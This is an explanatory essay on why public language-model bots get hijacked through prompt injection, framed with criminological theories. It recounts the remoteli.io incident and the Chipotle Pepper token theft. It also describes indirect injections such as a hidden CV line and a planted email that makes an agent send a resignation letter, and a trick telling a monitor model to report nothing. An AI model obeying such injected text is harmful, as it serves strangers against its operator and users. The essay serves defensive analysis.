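# Why publicly deployed language model bots attract opportunistic hijacking

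## How a public bot is hijacked, and the two theories used to explain it

A public bot is a language model system that any stranger can send text to. Some answer posts on a social network, while others deal with customers on a company website, callers on a phone line or contributors on a code-hosting site. The operator is the person or company that deploys the bot and writes its instructions. The platform is the service on which the bot runs or posts, such as X (formerly Twitter) or GitHub. Hijacking means writing messages to the bot that make it serve a stranger's purpose instead of the operator's, without needing a password or breaking into a server.

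Criminologists have studied for decades why thieves target some cars, shops and houses and not others, and two of their theories fit the hijacking of public bots well. Routine activity theory explains where and when offences happen, and situational crime prevention identifies changes to a setting that stop them. An early, well-documented case from Twitter in September 2022 helps illustrate both.

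### The remoteli.io bot

Remoteli.io, a website that gathers remote job openings, ran an automated Twitter account. It used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that other companies could pay to build into their products. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), the bot normally answered tweets directed to it with general remarks about the advantages of remote work.

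On 12 September Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted a demonstration unrelated to remoteli.io. He instructed GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was itself an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of the same date, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection". (The post dates Goodside's demonstration a day earlier, probably because of time zones.) The term now covers any text that a model treats as an instruction although the operator meant it as data.

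At least one person found the flaw before Goodside. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, wrote in a comment under Schneier (2022), *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems*, that he had discovered it on 3 May and responsibly disclosed it the same day. For four months, then, few people knew of the weakness.

On Thursday 15 September a few Twitter users tried the trick on the remoteli.io bot. It worked, the results spread, and hundreds of others copied them. Gizmodo and The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that users got the bot to take responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Others had it threaten people, draw pictures with keyboard characters or describe US congressmen as serial killers. The blog AI Weirdness collected milder results, including meowing and a haiku about pigeons. In Willison's favourite example, a user asked for a threat against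 the president and the bot replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

One user got the bot to disclose its instructions, a single line telling it to respond to the tweet with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we". The Decoder noted that some of the bot's other output broke Twitter's rules and could have gotten the account removed from the site. The bot shut down late that same day, three days after Goodside's tweet.

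### One text, two authors

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To turn it into a bot, the operator writes a fixed block of instructions, often with a few sample exchanges. When a stranger sends a message, the operator's software adds it to the end of the block. The model receives the combined text as a single prompt and continues it, and the software publishes the new text as the bot's reply.

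AI Weirdness built a toy version to show this. The fixed block of its prompt described an advice column that recommends a fictitious brand of glue for every problem, followed by three sample questions and answers. When a user asked how to bake a cake without eggs, the bot recommended glue. GPT-3 kept to this pattern as long as users asked for advice. But a user's message could also contain an instruction, which the software pasted into the same text as the operator's instructions, with nothing to mark it as less authoritative. When a user demanded a film review, the bot wrote one. Several attackers also added an invented example of the bot already complying. This made GPT-3 more likely to comply, because it had learned from text in which conversations tend to stay consistent.

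The film review still mentioned glue, and the threat against the president depended on his views about remote work, so the operator's instructions were affecting both outputs. The strangers had added their own instructions without deleting the operator's, and GPT-3 produced text that fitted both.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied such attacks on GPT-3 and distinguished goal hijacking, which changes what the bot does, from prompt leaking, which extracts the operator's instructions. Remoteli.io suffered both within a day. Simple handwritten inputs were enough in Perez and Ribeiro's tests, and they concluded that even low-skilled attackers could succeed. The attacks on Twitter support this conclusion, since most participants only had to copy a tweet and change the ending.

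### Why the flaw persists

Programmers had already faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites build commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, by inserting whatever a visitor types into a ready-made command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text as a command. In September 2022, Willison hoped that language models would get an equivalent, with one channel for instructions and another for data. In April 2023, he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

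The first attempted fixes had already failed. OpenAI offered one model with separate fields for instruction and input, but instructions placed in the input field could still override the developer's. Goodside suggested wrapping the stranger's text in quotation marks and a fixed format, which another user, Brian Mastenbrook, got past almost immediately. Several people proposed having a second model inspect the exchange for signs of an attack, and Marco Buono replied with an example in which the malicious text also included instructions for the second model to report nothing. In a follow-up post four days after his first, Willison was more worried that testing could never show a fix was secure, because a developer can try thousands of phrasings and still not know that the next stranger won't find one that works.

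Three years later, experts were no more hopeful about a complete cure. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the familiar comparison between the two attacks is misleading. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text it has. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, or they can mark the data as data. These measures help, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. Lists of forbidden phrases help less, because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

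His preferred comparison is the "confused deputy", a system that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he argued that language models are "inherently confusable" and that organisations should therefore work on making attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

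Two weeks later, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own web browser, in which a model reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to search for weaknesses, then trained the browser's model against what it found, and expected this cycle to reduce the risk materially.

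OpenAI has a browser to promote and little reason to exaggerate a permanent defect in it, so its admission deserves some weight. Its promise of a material reduction deserves less, because it gave no attack success rates from before and after the update. Neither statement proves that the problem is impossible to solve, and a different kind of model might one day keep instructions and data apart. In the meantime, some strangers will be able to redirect a public bot, and its operator has to estimate how often that will happen and how much it will matter.

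### Direct injection, indirect injection and misuse

The attackers of remoteli.io wrote to the bot directly, and it answered them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a page, message or file that a model will read later, usually while it is working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. In a more elaborate case found in testing, OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the model read the email and sent the resignation letter.

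The distinction between the two is less clear on a social network. Willison described the remoteli.io bot as replying to any mention of remote work, so it would have picked up tweets from people who had never addressed it. In practice, a direct attack requires the attacker to talk to the bot, while an indirect one can sit on a web page for months until a model reads it.

Hijacking also differs from using a chatbot to plan a crime. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's house is using it as a tool, and the neighbour is at risk. In a hijacking, the bot is the target, and the harm falls first on the operator, because the bot acts under the operator's name. The two can overlap, as when a stranger talks a shop's assistant into giving advice the shop would never have approved, but they call for different remedies. Willison told Ars Technica that an injection probably doesn't matter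 much if only the person using the tool sees its output, since that person may post an embarrassing screenshot but the harm is likely to end there. Remoteli.io's bot, by contrast, published every reply under the company's name.

### Routine activity theory

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply after the Second World War, even as people grew richer. Poverty and upbringing did not easily explain this rise. Cohen and Felson looked at the opportunities for crime in everyday life rather than the character of criminals.

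In their account, a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. A motivated offender is anyone inclined to commit the crime if the chance arises, and a capable guardian is any person or mechanism whose presence protects the target. A burglary, for example, takes someone willing to steal, a television light enough to carry and a house with nobody at home. A neighbour standing in the drive would probably prevent it, however willing the burglar.

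Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a guide for the British Home Office, added some points that also apply to bots. They preferred "target" to "victim" because the victim is often absent from the crime, as when a television is stolen while its owner is out. They held that a target's value, inertia, visibility and accessibility, all as the offender sees them, determine its risk. In their account, guardians are usually people such as doormen, co-workers or neighbours who happen to be nearby and aren't trying to prevent crime, and are seldom police officers. The UK's College of Policing also counts locks and other security devices as guardians.

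Crime can therefore rise without more criminals or more determined ones, if goods become lighter or more houses stand empty. Felson and Clarke reported that the best predictor of annual burglary rates in the 1960s and 1970s was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. They attributed much of the rest to homes left empty in the daytime as more women took full-time jobs. Felson was describing the success of his own theory, which is a reason for some caution, but the finding illustrates the kind of cause he and Cohen had in mind.

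The theory takes the offender's motivation as given. This matters little to an operator, since no company can change the motives of every Twitter user. A more serious concern is that almost any incident can be described in terms of the theory's three elements after it has happened. Applied to bots, the theory is informative only where it predicts that changing one of those elements will change the number of attacks.

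Remoteli.io fits the scheme easily. The motivated offenders were Twitter users who had just learned a trick and found it funny. The target was a bot that answered strangers in public, on demand and in a company's name. No capable guardian stood between the model's output and the public timeline, and the affair ended when the bot was switched off. The accounts differ on what brought the three together that Thursday. Willison wrote that the company released the bot on 15 September. If so, the target was new and people already knew the method. AI Weirdness described the bot as "usually faithful" to its message, which suggests that it had been running for a while and that only the attackers' knowledge was new.

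In this theory, an "offender" is whoever carries out the act, and the word implies no verdict on them. It is an awkward word here because most people who hijack bots are not criminals, and someone who gets a recruitment account to meow has probably broken no law. But criminologists have long used it for people like this. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, described a "mundane offender", an ordinary and basically law-abiding person with a conscience who occasionally does something of doubtful legality, such as speeding, fiddling expenses or "forgetting" to return a library book. Felson and Clarke recount similar evidence from experiments in the 1920s, in which American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins, and only a few of the children resisted every temptation.

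Such people are opportunistic attackers. They act because an easy chance has appeared, and did not choose the operator in advance. Cornish and Clarke would object to the label because they thought nearly all offending, including professional crime, was opportunistic. The label is still useful for distinguishing the crowd that attacked remoteli.io's bot from someone who spends weeks on one company's systems. Situational crime prevention can begin without a full understanding of the crowd's motives.

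### Situational crime prevention

The British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention from the late 1970s. The approach tries to change the setting in which an offender decides, rather than the offender's character. Its measures are designed for specific crimes, so one against stealing cars for joyriding may do nothing against stealing them for parts. The offender's view of the situation matters more than the owner's because the offender makes the choice. The teaching slides *Situational crime prevention* list "fun" among the rewards that may tip the decision, which fits pranks on bots better than material gain does.

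By 1997 Clarke's classification had 16 techniques. Cornish and Clarke's 2003 version has 25, grouped under five strategies with five techniques each. The everyday examples below come from Felson and Clarke and from the handout *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, which illustrates the 2003 classification.

- Increase the effort. A steering-column lock makes a car harder to drive away.
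- Increase the risks. People who go out in a group at night give a robber more witnesses to worry about.
- Reduce the rewards. A car radio that needs a PIN is of little use to whoever steals it.
- Reduce provocations. Efficient queues and polite service leave customers with less to get angry about.
- Remove excuses. A written rental agreement stops a tenant from pleading that nobody mentioned the rules.

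"Risk" here means the risk of getting caught, not the severity of punishment. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Increase the risks of crime* argues that offenders think about the chance of capture at the time, rather than the penalty, because they can do a great deal to avoid being caught but little about the penalty once they are.

Cornish and Clarke added the strategy of reducing provocations to their table late, in response to the psychologist and criminologist Richard Wortley. He had argued that a setting can make people want to offend, as well as offering opportunities to those who already do. It can prompt people, pressure them, provoke them or make the act seem permissible. For example, a customer who sees others shoplift may try it too. Cornish and Clarke accepted many of his techniques but were sceptical of his theory. They thought most serious crime comes from people who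 arrive ready to commit it, and that a single passing cue seldom turns anyone into an offender, so they kept opportunity at the centre of their approach.

Their disagreement affects which measures suit which attackers. Cornish and Clarke expected removing excuses to work mainly on mundane offenders, who still have scruples, and to have little effect on predatory ones, who have already set theirs aside. Measures that change effort, risk or reward should influence both. Cornish and Clarke also warned that petty or plainly unenforceable rules may seem like a challenge, even to people who would otherwise behave. A bot that announces that nobody can trick it would seem to present the same challenge.

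How far this applies to computers is less certain than the theory's reputation suggests. Felson and Clarke could point to nearly a hundred published case studies of situational prevention, but these concerned places and things such as car parks, telephones and shops. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a research review for the NSCR, the Dutch institute that studies crime and law enforcement, found that only warning banners had been tested in experiments of the required quality. These are short notices telling intruders that someone is watching or that what they are doing is illegal. In experiments on decoy computers set up to attract hackers, banners appeared to shorten intrusions significantly, but their effect on the number of intrusions was mixed. In the only experiment on a website offering barely legal pornography, a deterrent message halved the number of visits.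 None of these experiments involved a language model.

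## Who attacks public bots, and what they get from it

People attack public bots for different rewards, and a defence that removes one reward leaves the others in place, so an operator choosing between defences needs to know what attackers want. For example, deleting embarrassing replies within seconds gives someone who wanted a screenshot to post less reason to come back, but it doesn't reduce the reward for someone who wanted access to another person's account.

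### Five kinds of attacker

Pranksters want the bot to produce something funny or shocking, and they usually want other people to see it. Most of the Twitter users who attacked the remoteli.io bot seem to have been pranksters. Curious users mainly want to find out what the model will do, and may spend an evening on it without telling anyone.

Critics want to prove a point, for example that a company was careless or that AI developers have less control over their models than they claim. Unlike pranksters, they often care whose bot it is. Someone with a grievance against an airline would get little satisfaction from hijacking a florist's bot.

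Some attackers want free use of the model itself. The operator typically pays for every reply, so a shop's assistant that can also write essays or computer code is a free substitute for a subscription. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"), an article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, Brejlová warns that people can misuse simple customer-service bots in this way.

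Thieves want money, data or access. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) reports that attackers took over a number of high-profile Instagram accounts in the first week of June 2026 by manipulating Meta's AI support assistant. Some thieves target the model itself. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed AI models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. This is closer to a break-in than to hijacking by text, but it shows that criminals can make money from other people's models.

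The groups overlap. A joke at a company's expense can also be a criticism of it, and a curious person who gets a funny reply may well post it. Nobody seems to have counted how many attackers belong to each group, and each available source of evidence misses some attackers.

### What attackers say about their motives

The fullest account of attackers' motives is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; published in PLOS ONE in January 2025), which draws on interviews with 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The researchers recorded almost 27 hours of video calls in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of such attacks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). They let the conversations range widely and asked interviewees to demonstrate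 an attack on a shared screen.

The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates and 24 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part.

Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly out of curiosity and for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another described spending an hour or two on an experiment he hadn't really meant to start. Many were also worried about the technology and wanted people to see how easily it failed before companies built more products on it. Some already tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so. Many mentioned the recognition they got for a good find, and one said about 100,000 people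 had seen their tweet with a ChatGPT parody. Apart from the professionals, most estimated that a single attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

Inie and colleagues avoided percentages because they wanted to map the range of motives, not measure how common each one was. They used "most" to mean more than 14 people and "many" to mean between seven and 13. Their ranking of motives therefore holds for this group but can't be used to estimate what share of all attackers has each motive.

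The sample also excludes thieves by design. The researchers recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and defined the activity partly by its lack of malice. They acknowledged that interviewees were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Many of the examples also concern general-purpose models such as ChatGPT rather than bots that reply in public, so the attacker is often the only person who sees the result.

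Ordinary users, like enthusiasts, sometimes try to get around a chatbot's refusals for fun. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these regular users had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. They gave three motives about equally often: testing the chatbot's boundaries, entertaining themselves and getting the information they had asked for.

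Just over a third of the adults screened were weekly users, so roughly one UK adult in eleven had tried this by mid-2024. That figure doesn't measure how many would hijack a company's bot, because the question was broad enough to include someone who merely rephrased a refused request. But it does suggest that many people are willing to push against a model's limits, and that most of them would not think of themselves as attackers.

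### What people plant on web pages

Interviews and surveys depend on what people are willing to admit. Google instead looked for indirect prompt injections that people had already planted on the public web, and described the search in an April 2026 blog post. It searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots that each contain two to three billion pages.

The search began with software that picked out pages containing well-known attack phrases. Most of these pages turned out to be articles, research papers or teaching material about prompt injection, so the results needed filtering. Google's language model Gemini assessed the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the page's subject, and human reviewers then checked the results.

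Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners had hidden text that told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or asked them to add useful context when summarising the page. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Many wanted AI systems to stay away, and one tried to trap them with a link to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, though it thought these commands were unlikely to work. None of the malicious text made much use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and Google attributed most of it to individuals who were experimenting or playing pranks.

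The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret because the post doesn't include the underlying counts. It could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The low level of skill is also partly a product of the method, since a search for well-known phrases will mostly find people who copied them. Google warned that it may have missed less common wording.

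A bigger gap here is that Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or block crawlers, so it misses most social media, including most of X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Google has reserved these platforms for a separate study. Pranksters who want an audience are more likely to post there than to hide text on a small business's website, so the scan probably undercounts them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), another survey of web pages, also found little theft. It sorts the injections into six aims, the most common being to disrupt or degrade AI systems. Many other injections were defensive, meant to protect a site's data or detect AI visitors. Only 13 injections, on ten hosts, tried to extract data, typically by asking the model to reveal its instructions or other secrets. A site owner who uses injected text to keep AI systems out doesn't fit any of the five groups well, because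 the aim is closer to defense than attack.

Both studies suggest that thieves are a small minority of the people who plant such text on the open web. Thieves may still do a large share of the damage, because one stolen account can do more harm than a thousand pranks that make an assistant talk like a pirate.

### Website defacement as a precedent

Criminologists have studied website defacement, in which a hacker replaces the content of someone else's site, but they have not yet studied bot hijacking in any depth. In both, the attacker makes an organisation publish something it never approved, often gains no money from it and tends to want people to know. Many defacers report their successes to Zone-H, an online archive that verifies each claim and keeps a copy of the altered page. But defacement takes more technical skill than writing a message to a bot, and it is more clearly illegal.

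Zone-H asks each defacer to choose a reason from a short list, which has no option for money. Holt, Chermak and Freilich, in *An Assessment of Web Defacements against Government and Military Domains*, analysed the answers for attacks on US sites between 2012 and 2016. Defacers gave fun as the reason for 36.4% of 9,712 defacements of government sites, and the wish to be the best defacer for 16.5%. They gave politics for 8.8%, revenge for 6%, and no reason for about a quarter. For military sites, the figures were 50.9% for fun and 6.3% for politics. "Just for fun" is an easy answer to choose, and people who report to Zone-H are probably keener on recognition than those who don't. Even so, political attackers were far outnumbered on government and military sites, where one would most expect them.

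Many of these attackers were also opportunistic. Almost half of the attacks on government sites, and about 60% of those on military sites, were mass defacements, in which the attacker alters as many pages on a server as possible. Very few attacks relied on previously undisclosed weaknesses.

In *Website Defacement and Routine Activities*, Howell, Burruss and colleagues (2019) asked whether guardianship affects recreational and political attackers differently. They counted by country nearly 13,000 defacements from 2017 that Zone-H had marked as "special", most of them on government sites. They estimated how the count varied with country characteristics such as wealth, political freedom and the number of known computer vulnerabilities, adjusting for the number of internet users. Data were complete for 114 countries.

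The two measures of guardianship were the share of national income a country spent on its military and whether it had a computer emergency response team, a group of specialists who deal with attacks and publish advice on preventing them. The table gives the estimated change in defacements associated with each measure.

| Measure of guardianship | Recreational defacements | Political defacements |
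|---|---|---|
| Military spending higher by 1% of GDP | 48% fewer (p < 0.001) | 4% fewer (p = 0.76) |
| Country has an emergency response team | 75% more (p = 0.15) | 41% more (p = 0.57) |

Only the link between military spending and recreational defacement has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the measure had no real effect. Howell and colleagues concluded that capable guardianship deters recreational hackers but not political hackers, who care about a particular target.

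The tables support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The study had few political cases, an average of 3.4 per country, so its estimate for them is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 25% fewer political defacements to 24% more. The difference between the two kinds of attacker is better established, because the researchers tested it directly and found it statistically significant. The published averages are also inconsistent, since recreational and political defacements add up to slightly more than the total for all motives.

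A more serious weakness is how the study measured guardianship. A teenager who defaces a ministry's website for fun is unlikely to have looked up the country's defence budget, and much more of that budget goes to tanks and pensions than to protecting websites. Countries that spend heavily on their armed forces also differ from others in many ways that the study could not account for. Response teams are closer to guardians of websites, but they had no detectable effect, and the estimates for both kinds of defacement point in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Howell and colleagues wrote that their study was not a true test of routine activity theory and that it was unclear whether either measure captured guardianship at the level of a country.

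A study of individual sites avoids some of these problems. In *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks* (2020), van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt analyzed 138,361 defacements of Dutch websites between 2011 and 2017. They found partial support for routine activity theory and that attackers with different motives chose different kinds of target. Together, the defacement studies make it plausible that casual and committed attackers respond to different obstacles. The studies are too crude to show how large an obstacle has to be to deter an attacker, and none of them involved a bot.

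### When an attack is worth the trouble

Google explained the trend in its web scan in terms of costs and benefits. Planting instructions for AI systems used to be difficult, and the systems often failed to carry them out. Now they can do more for whoever controls them, and attackers can automate their own work. The same reasoning can be written as a simple rule for a single attacker, who goes ahead when

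F + p(M + A) > C + qS.

The left side contains the expected benefits. F is the fun of trying, which the attacker gets whether or not the attack works, p is the chance of success, M is the money a success would bring, and A is the value of the audience's attention. The right side contains the deterrents. C is the effort, and qS is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught (q) times the severity of the punishment (S). All values are as the attacker sees them, in arbitrary units.

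The rule makes the five groups easier to compare. The curious have a high F. Pranksters and critics have a high A, though for critics it may depend on which company owns the bot. For people after free service, M is roughly the subscription price they avoid paying. Thieves have a much larger M and may accept a small chance of success.

Two invented cases show why the differences matter. The numbers are illustrations and do not come from any study.

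- The prankster has F = 1, p = 0.5, M = 0, A = 8, C = 2 and qS = 0. The expected benefit is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and the cost is 2, so the prankster attacks.
- The thief has F = 0, p = 0.05, M = 1000, A = 0, C = 20 and qS = 10. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 1000 = 50 and the cost is 30, so the thief attacks too.

The next table shows how each of them responds to four changes, made one at a time.

| Change | Prankster (benefit, cost) | Thief (benefit, cost) |
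|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2: attacks | 50, 30: attacks |
| Effort rises by 4 | 5, 6: stops | 50, 34: attacks |
| The audience disappears | 1, 2: stops | 50, 30: attacks |
| The most anyone can steal is 100 | 5, 2: attacks | 5, 30: stops |
| The chance of success falls fivefold | 1.8, 2: stops | 10, 30: stops |

A little extra effort stops the prankster because the prankster had little to gain. To stop the thief by effort alone, the operator would have to raise the effort by at least 20. Capping the money an attacker can take deters the thief but not the prankster, who never expected any. An operator who has seen only pranks might therefore add a small obstacle, see the attacks almost disappear and conclude that the bot is safe, although a thief would have almost as much reason to attack as before.

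Making the bot harder to fool is the only one of the four changes that stops both the prankster and the thief, but its effect depends on how easily they can try again. Suppose retries are free and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The prankster's chance per attempt has fallen to 10%, but two attempts raise it to 19%, which makes the attack worthwhile again. The thief's has fallen to 1%, so the thief needs four attempts to make the attack worthwhile and about five to get back to the original 5%.

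After the fivefold cut, another attempt brings the thief an expected gain of 0.01 × 1000 = 10 and the prankster 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, plus any fun in trying again. If the time, money or risk involved outweighs that gain, attackers have no reason to retry, and the cut remains effective. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure or keep running into the same defence. Even so, how often a bot resists a single attack is a poor measure of its safety if strangers can send it a thousand messages.

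The rule also predicts that some people will attack no matter how much the model improves. A curious person with F = 3 and C = 2 will attack even if success is impossible, because the fun is in trying. Such attempts may do no harm, so operators learn more from counting successful hijackings than attempts.

### Do thrill-seekers calculate?

Some criminologists would object that people who do things for excitement don't weigh the pros and cons. Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, complained that researchers in this tradition reduce the question of criminality to "a two-inch formula", which fairly describes the rule above. He accepted that situational prevention works well against property crimes such as shoplifting and theft from vehicles, but doubted that it could do much about what he called expressive crimes, which people commit out of anger, excitement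 or a wish to escape routine. His examples include joyriding, starting fires and drunken violence. Hijacking a bot for fun seems to belong with them, although it is much milder.

Hayward also argued that security can make an offence more attractive. He wrote that joyriders often treat speed cameras as a challenge, and that graffiti artists, skateboarders and others admit being attracted by the signs meant to deter them.

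Farrell (2010) borrowed Hayward's title for his reply, *Situational crime prevention and its discontents*, in which he argued that situational prevention already applies to expressive crimes in many ways and that such crimes fit readily into a framework of choice. He concluded that Hayward's approach, cultural criminology, had little to offer anyone trying to reduce crime. In *A response to Farrell*, Hayward (2012) rejected that conclusion but added that he did not intend an outright critique of situational prevention, so by then the two disagreed less than their titles suggest.

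Part of this objection fails because many situational measures don't require the offender to calculate. Hayward mentions some of Felson's proposals against drunken violence, such as serving drinks in smaller glasses, and objects that they ignore the culture behind the drinking. They may, but a smaller glass can leave a man less drunk whether or not he thinks about it. Similarly, a limit on the number of messages applies to impulsive and calculating attackers alike.

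Some evidence also suggests that people who offend for recognition respond to their surroundings. In *Graffiti Writers Choose Locations that Optimize Exposure*, Kuralarasan, Bernasco and Vandeviver (2024) studied the centre of Ghent, Belgium, where 212 observers recorded 12,655 pieces of graffiti on 2,233 stretches of street in November 2017. Graffiti writers earn no money from their work, so if they choose places at all, they should choose ones where many people will see it. They favoured central streets and those with bars, night shops, homes and schools. The researchers concluded that rational choice applies to expressive offending too.

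The same pattern could arise if people wrote on the walls near where they drink or go to school. The study also measured exposure but not risk, so it can't show how writers weigh one against the other. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressive offenders are indifferent to their setting, and Farrell's argument is more convincing on that point.

Hayward's point about challenges still applies, because a harder target can be more rewarding. Kuralarasan and colleagues note from earlier research that graffiti writers gain more status from dangerous and hard-to-reach places. In the rule, F and A can rise along with C. The extra 4 points of effort that stopped the invented prankster would fail if the harder target raised the fun of trying from 1 to anything above 2, or the value of the audience's attention from 8 to anything above 10. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed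 said that breaking models had become a game, and harder levels do not put many players off. Extra effort probably deters such attackers best when it is tedious.

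## What makes a bot an easy and attractive target

The effort, risk and reward of hijacking a bot depend partly on its value, inertia, visibility and access, the four components of a target's suitability. A television next to a ground-floor window rates well on all four because it is worth money, one person can carry it, passers-by can see it and the window is easy to reach.

Three of the components apply to bots with little change, but inertia needs more adaptation because a bot has no weight. Here it means how strongly the bot resists a stranger's attempt to redirect it. Visibility also has a second part, because strangers need to know both that an account exists and that it is automated.

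The components correspond roughly to the terms of the attacker's rule. Value determines the money (M) and attention (A) that a success brings. Inertia affects the chance of success (p) and the effort (C), and poor access adds to the effort. Visibility determines how many people consider an attack at all.

### Value: voice, data, money and computing power

Bots attract pranksters and critics because they speak under their operator's name. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD got its bot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), his post about it went viral. The same poem from ChatGPT would have interested almost nobody. A bot still speaks under its operator's name after a prank, so the next stranger can use it too.

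Only some bots can give an attacker data or money. An account-recovery assistant may be able to hand over other people's accounts, as Meta's did, and a bot with a wallet can send cryptocurrency. Most shopping bots can do neither. But a stranger can use any public bot's computing power for other purposes.

The best-known example is Pepper, the assistant that takes orders and answers customers for the American restaurant chain Chipotle. In March 2026, people began sharing examples of Pepper answering programming questions. In June, the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers and built a tool that let other software use Pepper like a commercial language model. Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist", then connected Pepper to OpenCode, a free coding assistant, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. According to Gizmodo's *Should You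 Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, 824 people had starred the project on GitHub by 4 June and dozens had copied its code. Chipotle quickly changed Pepper so that the tool no longer worked.

The June project is easier to believe than the March posts. Dezendorf described his work to a reporter under his own name, and anyone could inspect the code. For March, CX Foundation relied on a LinkedIn post by the chief executive of Docket, a company that sells software for testing such bots and so benefits from embarrassing failures. Neither article quotes Chipotle. They are also hard to reconcile, because CX Foundation reported in March that Chipotle had fixed the problem, while the project's own page, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), described the bot as still live. Gizmodo reports that Pepper dates from 2020 and runs on Amelia, a conversation system made by IPsoft. If the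 reports are right, somebody must have added a language model later, because a customer-service system of that age could not have written working Python code. The project probably worked for a short time, but it remains unclear whether the March posts were genuine.

Odd replies are weak evidence of hijacking. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its mother unprompted. Woolworths attributed this to lines its staff had written to make Olive more personable.

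There is evidence beyond Chipotle that people use bots this way. In March 2026, an X user recommended Amazon's customer support as a way to use the model Claude for free, and an industry analyst later showed CX Foundation that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still answering unrelated requests. At a security conference in Prague, Chema Alonso of the internet company Cloudflare got a comics shop's bot to write computer code. Brejlová reports that he then built an interface through which he could ask the bot for a biscuit recipe, a science fiction story and more code. WorkOS, which sells login and security software, has seen people use stolen access to summarise large collections of documents and to produce fan fiction in bulk.

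Dezendorf told Gizmodo that ChipotlAI Max began as a joke but caught on because people want more AI than they can afford. Even large companies are cutting back. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* draws on leaked material from half a dozen firms, including at least one where monthly AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million. Computing power can also attract thieves because they can resell it. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* notes that a reseller who pays nothing for the model can make a good profit by charging 5% or 10% of the list price. Vercel, like WorkOS, sells protection against such theft, and its figure is a hypothetical example rather than an observed price.

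### What free computing costs the operator

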